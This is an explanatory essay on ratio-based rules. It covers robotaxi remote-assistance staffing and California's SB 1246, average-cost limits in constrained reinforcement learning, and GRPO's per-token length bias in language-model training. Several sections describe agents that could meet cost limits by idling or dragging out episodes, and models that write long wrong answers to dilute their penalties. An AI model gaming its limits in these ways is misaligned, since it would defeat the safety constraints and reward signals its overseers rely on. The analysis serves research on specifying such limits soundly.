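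Suppose 800 of these cars are in a blackout, and each asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. If they all kept moving, they would make 80 requests a minute. The 70 assistants can answer only 35 a minute, even if they ignore every other city. Waiting cars don't make new requests, so the queue levels off, with about 350 cars driving, 70 getting help and 380 waiting. Each request then takes about 11 minutes to reach an assistant. Yet an hour of such delays would raise the company's average wait for the year by only about a tenth of a second.

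Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and with that information the cars send fewer requests for confirmation. It has also set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. If the 800 cars in the example each sent one request an hour, 27 assistants could handle them, leaving 43 for the rest of the fleet.

A fix like this works for a problem the company has already identified. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a parking area at San Francisco's fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped city shuttles. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the cars had struggled with growing crowds and traffic. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Mayor Lurie wrote that "regulating for typical conditions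 is no longer enough."

### When every car calls at once

Suppose a rule requires one remote assistant for every five cars. A company has 1,000 cars and 200 assistants, and all the cars call for help at the same moment. If each call takes two minutes, the assistants help 200 cars every two minutes, and the queue clears in ten minutes. If the company grows to 10,000 cars, it must have 2,000 assistants, and the queue still clears in ten minutes, but ten times as many cars block the roads during that time.

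With N cars, k assistants and s minutes per call, the queue clears in

sN/k minutes

The rule fixes k/N, so the wait is the same for any fleet size, but the number of stopped cars grows with N. In the example, cars are stopped for six minutes on average, which adds up to 100 car-hours of delay for the small fleet and 1,000 for the large one.

| Cars in the fleet | Cars that call | Assistants | Minutes until the queue clears | Car-hours stopped |
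|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 33 |

Hiring more assistants reduces delay only up to a point, because each call takes two minutes. Even with one assistant per car, the large fleet would cause more than three times as much delay as the small one. Better software can reduce delay further. If only a tenth of the cars in the large fleet needed help, the total delay would be a third of the small fleet's.

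The harm also depends on where the cars are. If the company spread its 10,000 cars across ten cities with separate power supplies, a blackout would probably stop only one city's cars, and all 2,000 assistants could help them. If all 10,000 were in one city, the harm could grow faster than the fleet, because stopped cars get in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking others during the blackout, so assistants might have to free them in a particular order. He adds that if a power failure also took down all wireless networks, the cars could not get remote help.

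Like the staffing minimum for nursing homes, this ratio doesn't reward growth, and may discourage it by making each car more expensive to run. If all 3,000 of Waymo's cars were on the road, a ratio of one assistant to five cars would require 600, more than eight times the number on duty in February 2026. A ratio of one to three would require 1,000.

### How California's bill lost its ratio

State senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246 originally required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis, according to the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) records that the committee amended the bill on May 14, 2026, and the next version required one for every five. The Senate passed the bill 27 to 9. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, recommended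 removing the ratio, and the final law doesn't have one.

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) in California sponsored the bill, arguing that the blackout had shown existing practices and rules to be "inadequate for the scale of AV deployment already underway." SEIU also wanted remote assistance jobs to stay in the United States because robotaxis replace American drivers. About half of Waymo's assistants work abroad.

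The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association opposed putting any ratio into law. It wanted legislators to wait for the results of a rule, in force since July 2026, that requires companies to connect emergency officials to a human operator within 30 seconds. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticized the one-to-three version for imposing "rigid, prescriptive rules" instead of performance-based standards. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, also argued that the bill would restart a regulatory process the state had begun two years earlier.

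A performance standard sets a required result, such as an answer within 30 seconds, and lets each company decide how many people it needs to achieve it. That flexibility is a good argument against a fixed ratio, which makes a company whose cars rarely need help hire as many people per car as one whose cars need help constantly. But the 30-second rule applies to calls from emergency officials, so it would not have required Waymo to answer help requests from its own cars faster during the blackout.

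The committee accepted much of the industry's case. It thought that setting a ratio in law based on today's cars was unreasonable because the technology would keep improving, and that the proposed $5,000 penalty for violating the ratio was too burdensome for a new industry.

### How many cars one person can supervise

The committee also considered *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study by Bogg and Birrell. According to the committee's analysis, they found that one person can best supervise five to seven automated vehicles. Supervisors' awareness and decisions were best with five vehicles, and they could handle up to nine for a short time before their performance dropped sharply. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene unnecessarily.

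These results favor a ratio of one to five over one to three, at least for people who monitor cars continuously. Bogg and Birrell studied only that task, which Waymo's assistants don't perform, so their finding is weak evidence that 43 cars per assistant is too many. The committee noted that the same research suggests one person can safely supervise more than five vehicles, but nine is far below 43. Bogg and Birrell also didn't examine how many assistants a company needs when hundreds of cars request help at once.

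### What the final law requires

The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, as Chapter 1021 of that year's statutes, and its requirements take effect on July 1, 2028. A company will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own design, hazard analysis and capacity planning. It must also have enough remote staff to respond immediately whenever a car needs support, except when a car loses its cellular connection because of a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control.

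When a car crashes or blocks traffic, or when emergency officials ask for help, the company must immediately send a technician. It must also tell local authorities where its affected cars are during a fleetwide failure that could create a traffic hazard or impede emergency services. An earlier version of the bill defined such a failure as any event that could affect "multiple" vehicles. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned that this could overload emergency officials with notices of minor incidents. The final definition refers to "a substantial number" of a company's cars in one local jurisdiction but gives no figure.

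Read literally, the staffing duty is stricter than either ratio that legislators dropped. If 1,000 cars request help at once, the company needs 1,000 assistants to respond to all of them immediately, while a ratio of one to five would have required only 200. In practice, staffing depends largely on how severe a disruption the company plans for. Waymo called the 2025 blackout "a novel challenge," so its earlier plans might not have included one on that scale. The law also allows a company to double its fleet if it expands its staff and communications capacity to match.

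The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must publish quarterly statistics for each company, based on records of technicians' response times and of how the company handled blocked roads and fleetwide failures. It must also adopt guidelines for how quickly technicians should arrive, and must consider the size and concentration of a company's fleet and whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once when writing them.

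Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or report a fleetwide failure. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each commercial robotaxi that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. The maximum total for this second penalty rises with the number of cars in the way. But in the example with one assistant per five cars, every car moves within ten minutes, so the company would owe nothing for the delays, whether it had 1,000 cars or 10,000.

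Neither penalty applies to a shortage of remote assistants. The DMV enforces the staffing requirement through permits. It can't renew a company's permit, or extend it to new areas or driving conditions, unless the company certifies that it complies.

### Limiting the number of cars

The DMV can also limit a fleet directly. Until April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules. Under new regulations, it can instead reduce the number of cars the company operates each day in a particular area, or restrict where and when they drive. A limit on the number of cars is an absolute cap on exposure. If a company may operate only 1,000 cars in a city, no more than 1,000 can block the roads at once, however many assistants the company employs.

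This is a penalty for companies with safety problems, so it doesn't stop a company in good standing from growing. A company can also ask the DMV to lift the restriction once it has corrected the problem. A permanent cap would protect the city on its worst day but reduce the number of rides the rest of the time. More people could also die if passengers switched to more dangerous cars. Waymo says its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers do.

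A temporary limit avoids much of this drawback. Under state law, emergency officials can order robotaxis to leave or avoid an area, and a company must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes. The order effectively caps the number of robotaxis in that area at zero for as long as the emergency lasts. It is most useful before the cars get stuck, since a car already waiting for an assistant at a dark intersection may not be able to leave.

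## Average-cost limits in reinforcement learning

Robotaxi rules apply to the companies that run the cars, but engineers can also build a limit into the training of a software agent, such as a cap on average cost per step. An agent under such a limit can cause more total harm while staying within it by running for longer. If the agent decides how long a task lasts, it may be able to meet the limit by taking extra harmless steps to lower the average.

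In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. A constrained Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that must also keep a separate cost below a limit. "Markov" means the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

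*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) gives the example of a wireless sensor that earns a reward of 1 for each data packet it delivers. Sending a packet takes power, and the sensor must keep its average power use within a limit, so it may wait until the radio channel is good or many packets have piled up.

### Three ways to limit cost

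Let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be the costs at successive steps, and let E[…] stand for an expected value, the average over all the ways chance could turn out. An average-cost limit applies to the cost per step in the long run:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T]/T ≤ b as T grows without end

A discounted limit gives later costs less weight, using a factor γ slightly below 1:

E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, define both. A per-episode limit applies to the total cost of one attempt at a task, such as a game or a delivery, that lasts H steps:

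E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ B

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study limits of this form.

An average-cost limit of b allows an agent a total cost of bT over T steps. At a limit of 0.01, that is 100 in 10,000 steps and 10,000 in a million. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) measures how far an agent has exceeded its limit by subtracting bT from its total cost, so the amount it may incur without a violation grows with every step. A long-run average also ignores temporary harm. An agent that incurs a cost of 1,000 in its first 1,000 steps and nothing afterwards has a long-run average of zero.

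A limit on discounted cost has the opposite problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost of 0.01 per step adds up to a discounted total of 1. But an agent that incurs no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of only 0.66. It would meet a limit of 1, although its long-run average cost is 100 times the steady agent's. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding bound on average cost.

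A per-episode limit of B bounds the total cost only within a single episode. Over K episodes it permits a total cost of BK, so it is a ratio rule with episodes as the denominator.

### Why an extra step can earn a reward

Suppose an agent attempts the same task many times and can choose how many steps, N, each attempt takes. In the long run, its cost per step is the expected cost of an episode divided by the expected length, as *Dynamic Optimization and Learning for Renewal Systems* (2010) explains. The limit is therefore

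E[Σc]/E[N] ≤ b

where Σc is the sum of the costs in one episode. Multiplying by E[N] gives E[Σc] ≤ bE[N]. Since bN is what you get by adding b once for every step, the limit is the same as

E[Σ(c − b)] ≤ 0

Now let r be the reward at each step, and suppose the agent maximizes its expected total reward per episode, E[Σr]. Adding the limit with a multiplier λ, as for the firm with an emissions standard, gives

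E[Σ(r − λ(c − b))]

Each step is therefore worth r − λc + λb to the agent. The agent loses λ for each unit of cost but gains λb for every step, whatever happens in it. When the limit binds, an agent with nothing useful left to do can still gain by continuing.

The effect disappears if every episode has the same length, H, because the bonus then adds up to λbH under any policy and can't influence the agent's choices. The limit is then equivalent to a cap of bH on the expected cost of an episode. An agent trained to maximize reward per step, instead of reward per episode, also has less reason to prolong a task, because idle steps lower its average reward along with its average cost.

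*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) notes that most reinforcement learning theory assumes a fixed episode length. It also notes that in robotics the learner often controls the length, since an episode ends when the robot completes its task. Language models also determine the length of their answers during training, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

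### One crossing per hundred steps

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a busy road for each delivery. A crossing takes one step and has a cost of 1, a step spent waiting on the sidewalk has a cost of 0, and the limit on average cost is 0.01 per step. The robot can comply by waiting 99 steps for every crossing, because 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01.

| Crossings | Waiting steps | Total steps | Cost per step | Total cost |
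|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The change from the first row to the second is dilution. The robot waits for another 800 steps and now meets the limit, but it makes as many crossings as before. Each later row shows scaling, with ten times as many crossings and waiting steps as the row above it. The limit allows this to continue indefinitely, while an absolute cap of 10 would stop the robot after its tenth crossing.

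How much the limit discourages crossing depends on how much reward the robot loses by waiting. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10 and each waiting step loses 0.02. The 99 waiting steps then lose 1.98, leaving a gain of 8.02 per delivery. The multiplier gives the same result. Waiting is worthwhile when λb offsets the loss of 0.02, so λ is 2, and the crossing is worth 10 − 2 × (1 − 0.01) = 8.02. The limit therefore reduces the value of each crossing by 1.98. If waiting lost no reward, the limit would not reduce that value, and the robot would make every delivery available. If each waiting step lost more than about 0.10, 99 steps would lose more than the delivery earns, and the robot would stay at home.

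### What trained agents have done

Mathematically, an average-cost limit gives agents an incentive to comply by idling or prolonging their episodes, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether they do so.

Zhang and Ross trained simulated robots to move while keeping their average speed below 2.0. They calculated each robot's average by dividing its total cost by the number of steps, up to 1,000. The robots learned to perform well while staying within the limit. But a robot can average 2.0 by moving steadily or by alternating between 4.0 and a standstill, and Zhang and Ross did not examine which the robots did.

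There is better evidence that agents respond to a reward for each step. In imitation learning, an agent learns from examples of good behavior, and some methods generate a reward that is positive at every step. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that such agents stayed alive instead of completing their task. Agents with negative rewards tended to end the episode early, which in simple environments was enough for them to complete the task even without examples.

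*DERAIL* (2020) tests for this problem with a small task. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns 1 in one version, so the agent should continue, and loses 1 in the other, so it should stop. A method biased toward either choice will do well in one version and badly in the other.

The size of the reward matters too. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step on which it hadn't fallen. The walker did best with a bonus of 1. Without a bonus, it struggled to learn to walk, and when the bonus was too large, it collected the bonus and neglected the other rewards. In the delivery example, λb is only 0.02 per step, compared with 10 for a delivery. A learning algorithm might not learn from such a small incentive, especially if the benefit comes 99 steps later.

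More recently, *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for training agents that inspect images and use tools. One is cumulative and credits, at every step, all the subgoals achieved so far, while the other credits only changes. In a 20-step episode, a subgoal achieved at step 5 is rewarded 16 times under the cumulative reward and once under the other. Agents rewarded only for changes fully completed 3.2 percentage points more of the test tasks. This shows that rewarding the same achievement repeatedly can make training less effective. It doesn't show that agents prolong their episodes, because they had a fixed budget of actions.

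A limit on total cost per episode can make an agent look safer simply because its episodes are short. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) compares two training methods on a simulated hopping robot whose episodes can end early. One method had a lower cost per episode, but its episodes were much shorter. By a measure that accounts for episode length and the longest unbroken run of costly steps, the other method was safer early in training. An agent that ends its episodes quickly can have a low cost in each one and still accumulate a high total cost, because it starts more of them.

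Engineers sometimes want longer episodes. *RVI-SAC* (2024) trains agents with a limit on how often they reach a state that ends the episode, such as a fall. A robot can meet this limit by staying upright for longer, as the engineers intend. The multiplier on the limit serves as a penalty for each restart, so the engineers don't have to choose the penalty by hand.

### Violations that vanish only on average

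An agent usually can't meet its limit from the start, because it hasn't yet learned the consequences of its actions. Theorists therefore prove bounds on the total violation, the amount by which the agent's cost exceeds its allowance during learning. They also bound its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy that meets the limit.

Many of these bounds grow like √T. Dividing by T gives a bound on the violation per step that shrinks toward zero like 1/√T, but the total violation can keep growing. The table omits the constants in these bounds, so it shows only how they grow.

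| Steps | Allowance at b = 0.01 | Violation of √T | Violation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

If each unit of cost is a collision, the agent may have 1,000 collisions beyond its allowance in a million steps, even though its average is close to the limit. This excess is most serious early on, when it can bring total collisions to twice the number allowed. In a long run, the allowed collisions are the larger problem. After 100 million steps, they outnumber the excess 100 to 1, so an algorithm that learned faster would barely change the total.

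Progress on average-cost limits has been slow. Singh and colleagues proved a bound that grows like T^(2/3) over T steps, which is 10,000 at a million steps. In September 2025, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* still described the problem as poorly understood. A year later, Yu, Bae and Lee proved a √T bound on both violation and regret for a practical algorithm in a broad class of environments with finitely many states. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee slower growth in both.

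Their algorithm keeps a running balance of how far the agent has exceeded its limit. The larger the balance, the larger the penalty for further costs, up to a maximum. If the agent has stayed below its limit, the balance is negative, and the agent can incur extra cost without a penalty until the balance reaches zero.

### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

This kind of bookkeeping lets violations and surpluses cancel. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the expected costs of successive episodes under a limit of B. Theorists measure the violation over K episodes either with a signed sum or with a sum of only the positive parts:

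Signed: (C₁ − B) + (C₂ − B) + … + (C_K − B)

Positive parts only: max(0, C₁ − B) + max(0, C₂ − B) + … + max(0, C_K − B)

Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent alternates between episodes with a cost of 0 and episodes with a cost of 20. After 100 episodes, the signed differences between cost and limit sum to zero. The positive differences alone sum to 500, because 50 episodes exceeded the limit by 10 each.

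Common training methods can produce this pattern. They raise the multiplier λ after a violation, which makes the agent more cautious, and lower it once the agent is safe. As a result, the agent can swing back and forth around the best safe policy. Müller and colleagues warn that it may then violate the limit heavily during learning even though it is safe on average. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), earlier methods of this type could be unsafe in half of all episodes.

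Some algorithms deliberately use good results to offset bad ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) discusses limits on how far an agent's performance may fall below that of an existing policy. If the limit applies to the cumulative total, the agent can build up a surplus by following the existing policy at first, then use it to offset losses from risky experiments. A limit on every episode prevents this.

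Whether it matters that low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones depends on the harm. If the cost is tons of carbon dioxide, an episode that emits 20 followed by one that emits nothing is about as bad as two that emit 10. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the counterexample of automated anesthesia, where a few severe errors can cause irreversible harm, however careful the system is with other patients. But counting only the amounts above the limit, with no offsetting, doesn't reduce the permitted total. If the limit is 10 per episode, an agent that incurs exactly 10 in each of 100 episodes has no violation by either measure, yet its total cost is 1,000, the same as that of an agent that alternates between 0 and 20.

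Theorists can now bound the stricter measure well. A bound of √K on the positive parts limits the number of bad episodes. For a million episodes, √K is 1,000, so at most 10,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, leaving out constants. Müller and colleagues proved such a bound for an agent that starts with a policy known to be safe. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, proved one without that requirement, even when rewards and costs change unpredictably between episodes. They assume that at least one policy would meet the limit in every episode, and that the agent learns the full reward and cost functions after each episode.

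### What zero violation requires

An algorithm can reduce violations further by aiming for a stricter limit than the real one. The margin between the two is wide at first and shrinks as the agent learns. If it shrinks too fast, the agent violates the real limit, and if it shrinks too slowly, the agent loses too much reward. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021) use this method for average-cost limits in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*. The "zero" in the title means that the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs, so the agent can still violate the limit early in training.

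Their bound allows surpluses in some episodes to cancel violations in others. Zuo and colleagues also keep the sum of the violations nearly constant when surpluses are not counted. They do this with a shrinking margin, which must be large enough to cover the likely errors in each episode. The margin reduces reward, and their bound on regret grows like T^(5/6), where T is the number of episodes, rather than √T. For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000 and √T is 1,000.

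To avoid violations from the first episode onward, the agent needs a safe policy to start with. Müller and colleagues give the example of a race car that has to stay on the track and could do so by driving very slowly. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) has the agent follow such a policy until it has enough data to confirm that others are safe. Li and colleagues show that the agent can also extract a safe policy from enough records of past behavior.

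Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extend this approach to environments with too many states to list. Their agent estimates the rewards of untried policies optimistically, but uses a policy only if it would meet the limit even under pessimistic estimates of safety. When the estimates are too uncertain for a new policy to pass this test, the agent returns to the known safe policy. That policy has to meet the limit with room to spare, because otherwise no nearby policy would pass.

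The agent needs much more experience when no policy can stay far within the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy, both when a small violation is allowed and when none is. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for zero violation is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ measures how far within the limit a policy can stay. With 100 steps per episode, the agent may need 100 times as many episodes if ζ is 10, and 10,000 times as many if ζ is 1.

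Even a guarantee for every episode usually limits only the expected cost, and holds only with high probability. A policy with a cost of 0 in 99 out of 100 episodes and 100 in the remaining one meets a limit of 1, because its expected cost is 1. A limit on every step would be stricter, but Kitamura and colleagues note that it can be too strict. For example, a drone can safely use a lot of power for a moment, as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

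Yu, Bae and Lee describe an earlier method that controls the actual cost instead of its expected value. It tracks how much of a safety budget the agent has left and imposes an infinite penalty for exceeding it. If the budget resets to 1 each episode, the agent can incur a total cost of 1,000 over 1,000 episodes without violating the limit.

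## Penalties per token in training language models

A widely used method for training language models divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the number of tokens in it, the words and pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. The model can therefore lower the penalty on each token by making a wrong answer longer, much as extra steps lowered a robot's cost per step under an average-cost limit. A long wrong answer mostly wastes computing time, so length is not dangerous in itself. The case is useful because the model controls the denominator, the number of tokens, and researchers can measure how much it grows.

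### How GRPO scores an answer

The company DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Earlier methods usually trained a second model to predict how good an answer would be. GRPO saves memory by comparing several answers to the same question instead, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*.

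For each question, the model writes G answers. A program gives each one a reward R, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Training adjusts the model to increase

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜAᵢ

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives token t of that answer, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer. Increasing the sum makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. The full formula also limits how much a single update can gain by changing ρ.

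The term 1/|yᵢ| divides each answer's advantage among its tokens. If the model writes four answers, two right and two wrong, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
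| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Training pushes ten times less hard against each token of the long wrong answer than against each token of the short one. For a single small update, and leaving out the standard deviation, GRPO has the same effect as training the model to maximize

(R − m)/|y|

where m is the group's mean reward, treated as fixed. With m at 0.5, a wrong answer scores −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.0005 at 1,000, so 900 useless tokens remove nine tenths of the penalty. A right answer scores 0.005 at 100 tokens and 0.0005 at 1,000, so the same division favors brevity when the model is right.

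The incentive disappears if all answers have the same length, as it did for agents with fixed episodes. It also disappears on questions where every answer in the group is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero.

### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed a corrected method called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. With a constant of 1,000, every token in the example would have a weight of 0.0005 or −0.0005, whatever the length of the answer.

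The bias is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source versions they examined of PPO, an earlier method whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where text is packed into blocks of a fixed length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

To test the correction, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods as the model improved. Under GRPO, they kept growing even when the improvement slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics tests, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. The researchers also used Dr. GRPO to train a larger model that solved 43.3 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition,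 a record for its size at the time, so the division evidently wasn't needed for good results.

This experiment removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't show which of them lengthened the answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that dividing by the standard deviation can also lengthen answers. In that study, models learned Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Answers lengthened faster with the division than without it. The extra growth disappeared when models learned only from right answers and remained when they learned only from wrong ones. One possible reason is that a penalty on a wrong answer also lowers the probability of the token that ends it.

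Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, isolated the length term better. They kept the standard deviation term and compared dividing by each answer's own length, as GRPO does, with dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's method, wrong answers ran much longer than right ones, which suggests that training did too little to discourage long wrong answers. Training with the same method was stable on a model that already wrote long answers. The standard deviation of answer length for the same question was 110 percent of the mean in the first model and 45 percent in the second, so a bias that works through differences in length should be stronger in the first.

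### Learning to reason or learning to ramble

DeepSeek attributed R1's increasingly long answers to the model learning to reflect on and check its work. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that researchers often mistake the length bias for "learning to reason". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with GRPO and tracked the length of right and wrong answers separately. Right answers grew only slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, accounting for most of the increase.

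The researchers also trained the model with a simpler method that makes right answers more likely and, in one version, wrong answers less likely. Answer length stayed roughly constant when the model learned only from right answers and increased when it also learned from wrong ones. Learning from wrong answers also raised accuracy from 54 to 66 percent, but in a smaller model it lowered accuracy from 44 to 38 percent.

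These results show that wrong answers drive the growth, but not that dividing by length is the reason, because Samineni and colleagues didn't run GRPO without that step. The number of wrong answers also fell during training, and those that remained may have been to harder questions, which tend to require more work.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider the length bias in GRPO minor because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the pressure to shorten right answers could offset the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. However, a right answer can't shrink below the length the question requires, while a wrong one can grow to the maximum length. They didn't test GRPO without dividing by response length.

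Some growth in length is probably useful. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO lengthens answers only when right answers are longer than wrong ones. The derivation seems to give all tokens equal weight, so it fits Dr. GRPO better than the original method. If the derivation holds, answers still grow under Dr. GRPO because longer answers are right more often.

Even so, Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length when they trained models with different penalties on length. On one competition test, a model that used about 6,600 tokens per answer was right 24.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a version that used more than 12,000. With longer answers, the model's most common answer to a question was more often right, but its individual answers varied more.

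The reward itself can also lengthen or shorten answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO doubled a chat model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens because the reward favored long answers. Rescaling the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens with comparable or better quality. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers under ordinary GRPO shrank to almost nothing because the model learned to skip the reasoning and give only a short answer.

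There is evidence that some models are biased toward long wrong answers, but not enough to estimate how much of the growth in length this bias explains in general. The bias also seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared learning from right answers with learning from wrong ones and found the same performance trends after correcting the bias.

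### Shorter answers under GSPO

The main experiments by Liu, Yin and colleagues concern a related method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). Instead of a separate probability ratio for each token, GSPO uses one for the whole answer:

sᵢ = (new probability of answer i/old probability of answer i)^(1/|yᵢ|)

Training then increases the average of sᵢAᵢ over the group. The length now appears as an exponent, but it has much the same effect, because each token's contribution to the gradient of the objective again contains the factor 1/|yᵢ|.

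The direction differs because of clipping, which makes training ignore a token or answer whose probability has already changed too much. GRPO clips individual tokens, while GSPO clips whole answers and so discards many more tokens. In the usual setup, the limit is also tighter for wrong answers than for right ones, so GSPO discards more of the wrong ones. The update then depends mostly on right answers, and the division favors the short ones among them.

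The researchers trained the same image-and-text model with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the formula. Its answers became longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training questions made answers grow under GSPO too.

They then corrected GSPO by multiplying each answer's term by its length, which cancels the division. They call the result Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO). Both text models they tested wrote longer and more accurate answers with it:

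| Model | Tokens per answer, GSPO | Tokens per answer, LUSPO | Average accuracy, GSPO | Average accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Removing the same factor shortened wrong answers in one method and lengthened answers overall in the other. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) describes GRPO as favoring shorter responses, which is true of its right answers. A ratio in the training formula pushes the model to change the denominator, but whether the denominator grows or shrinks depends on which answers carry the most weight.

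### Rewards for the share of supported claims

Some developers train models to be factual by rewarding the share of an answer's claims that are true. *FLAME* (2024) describes an early version, which computes the proportion of correct facts in each answer. This reward is a ratio rule, and the model controls both the number of true claims and the total number of claims.

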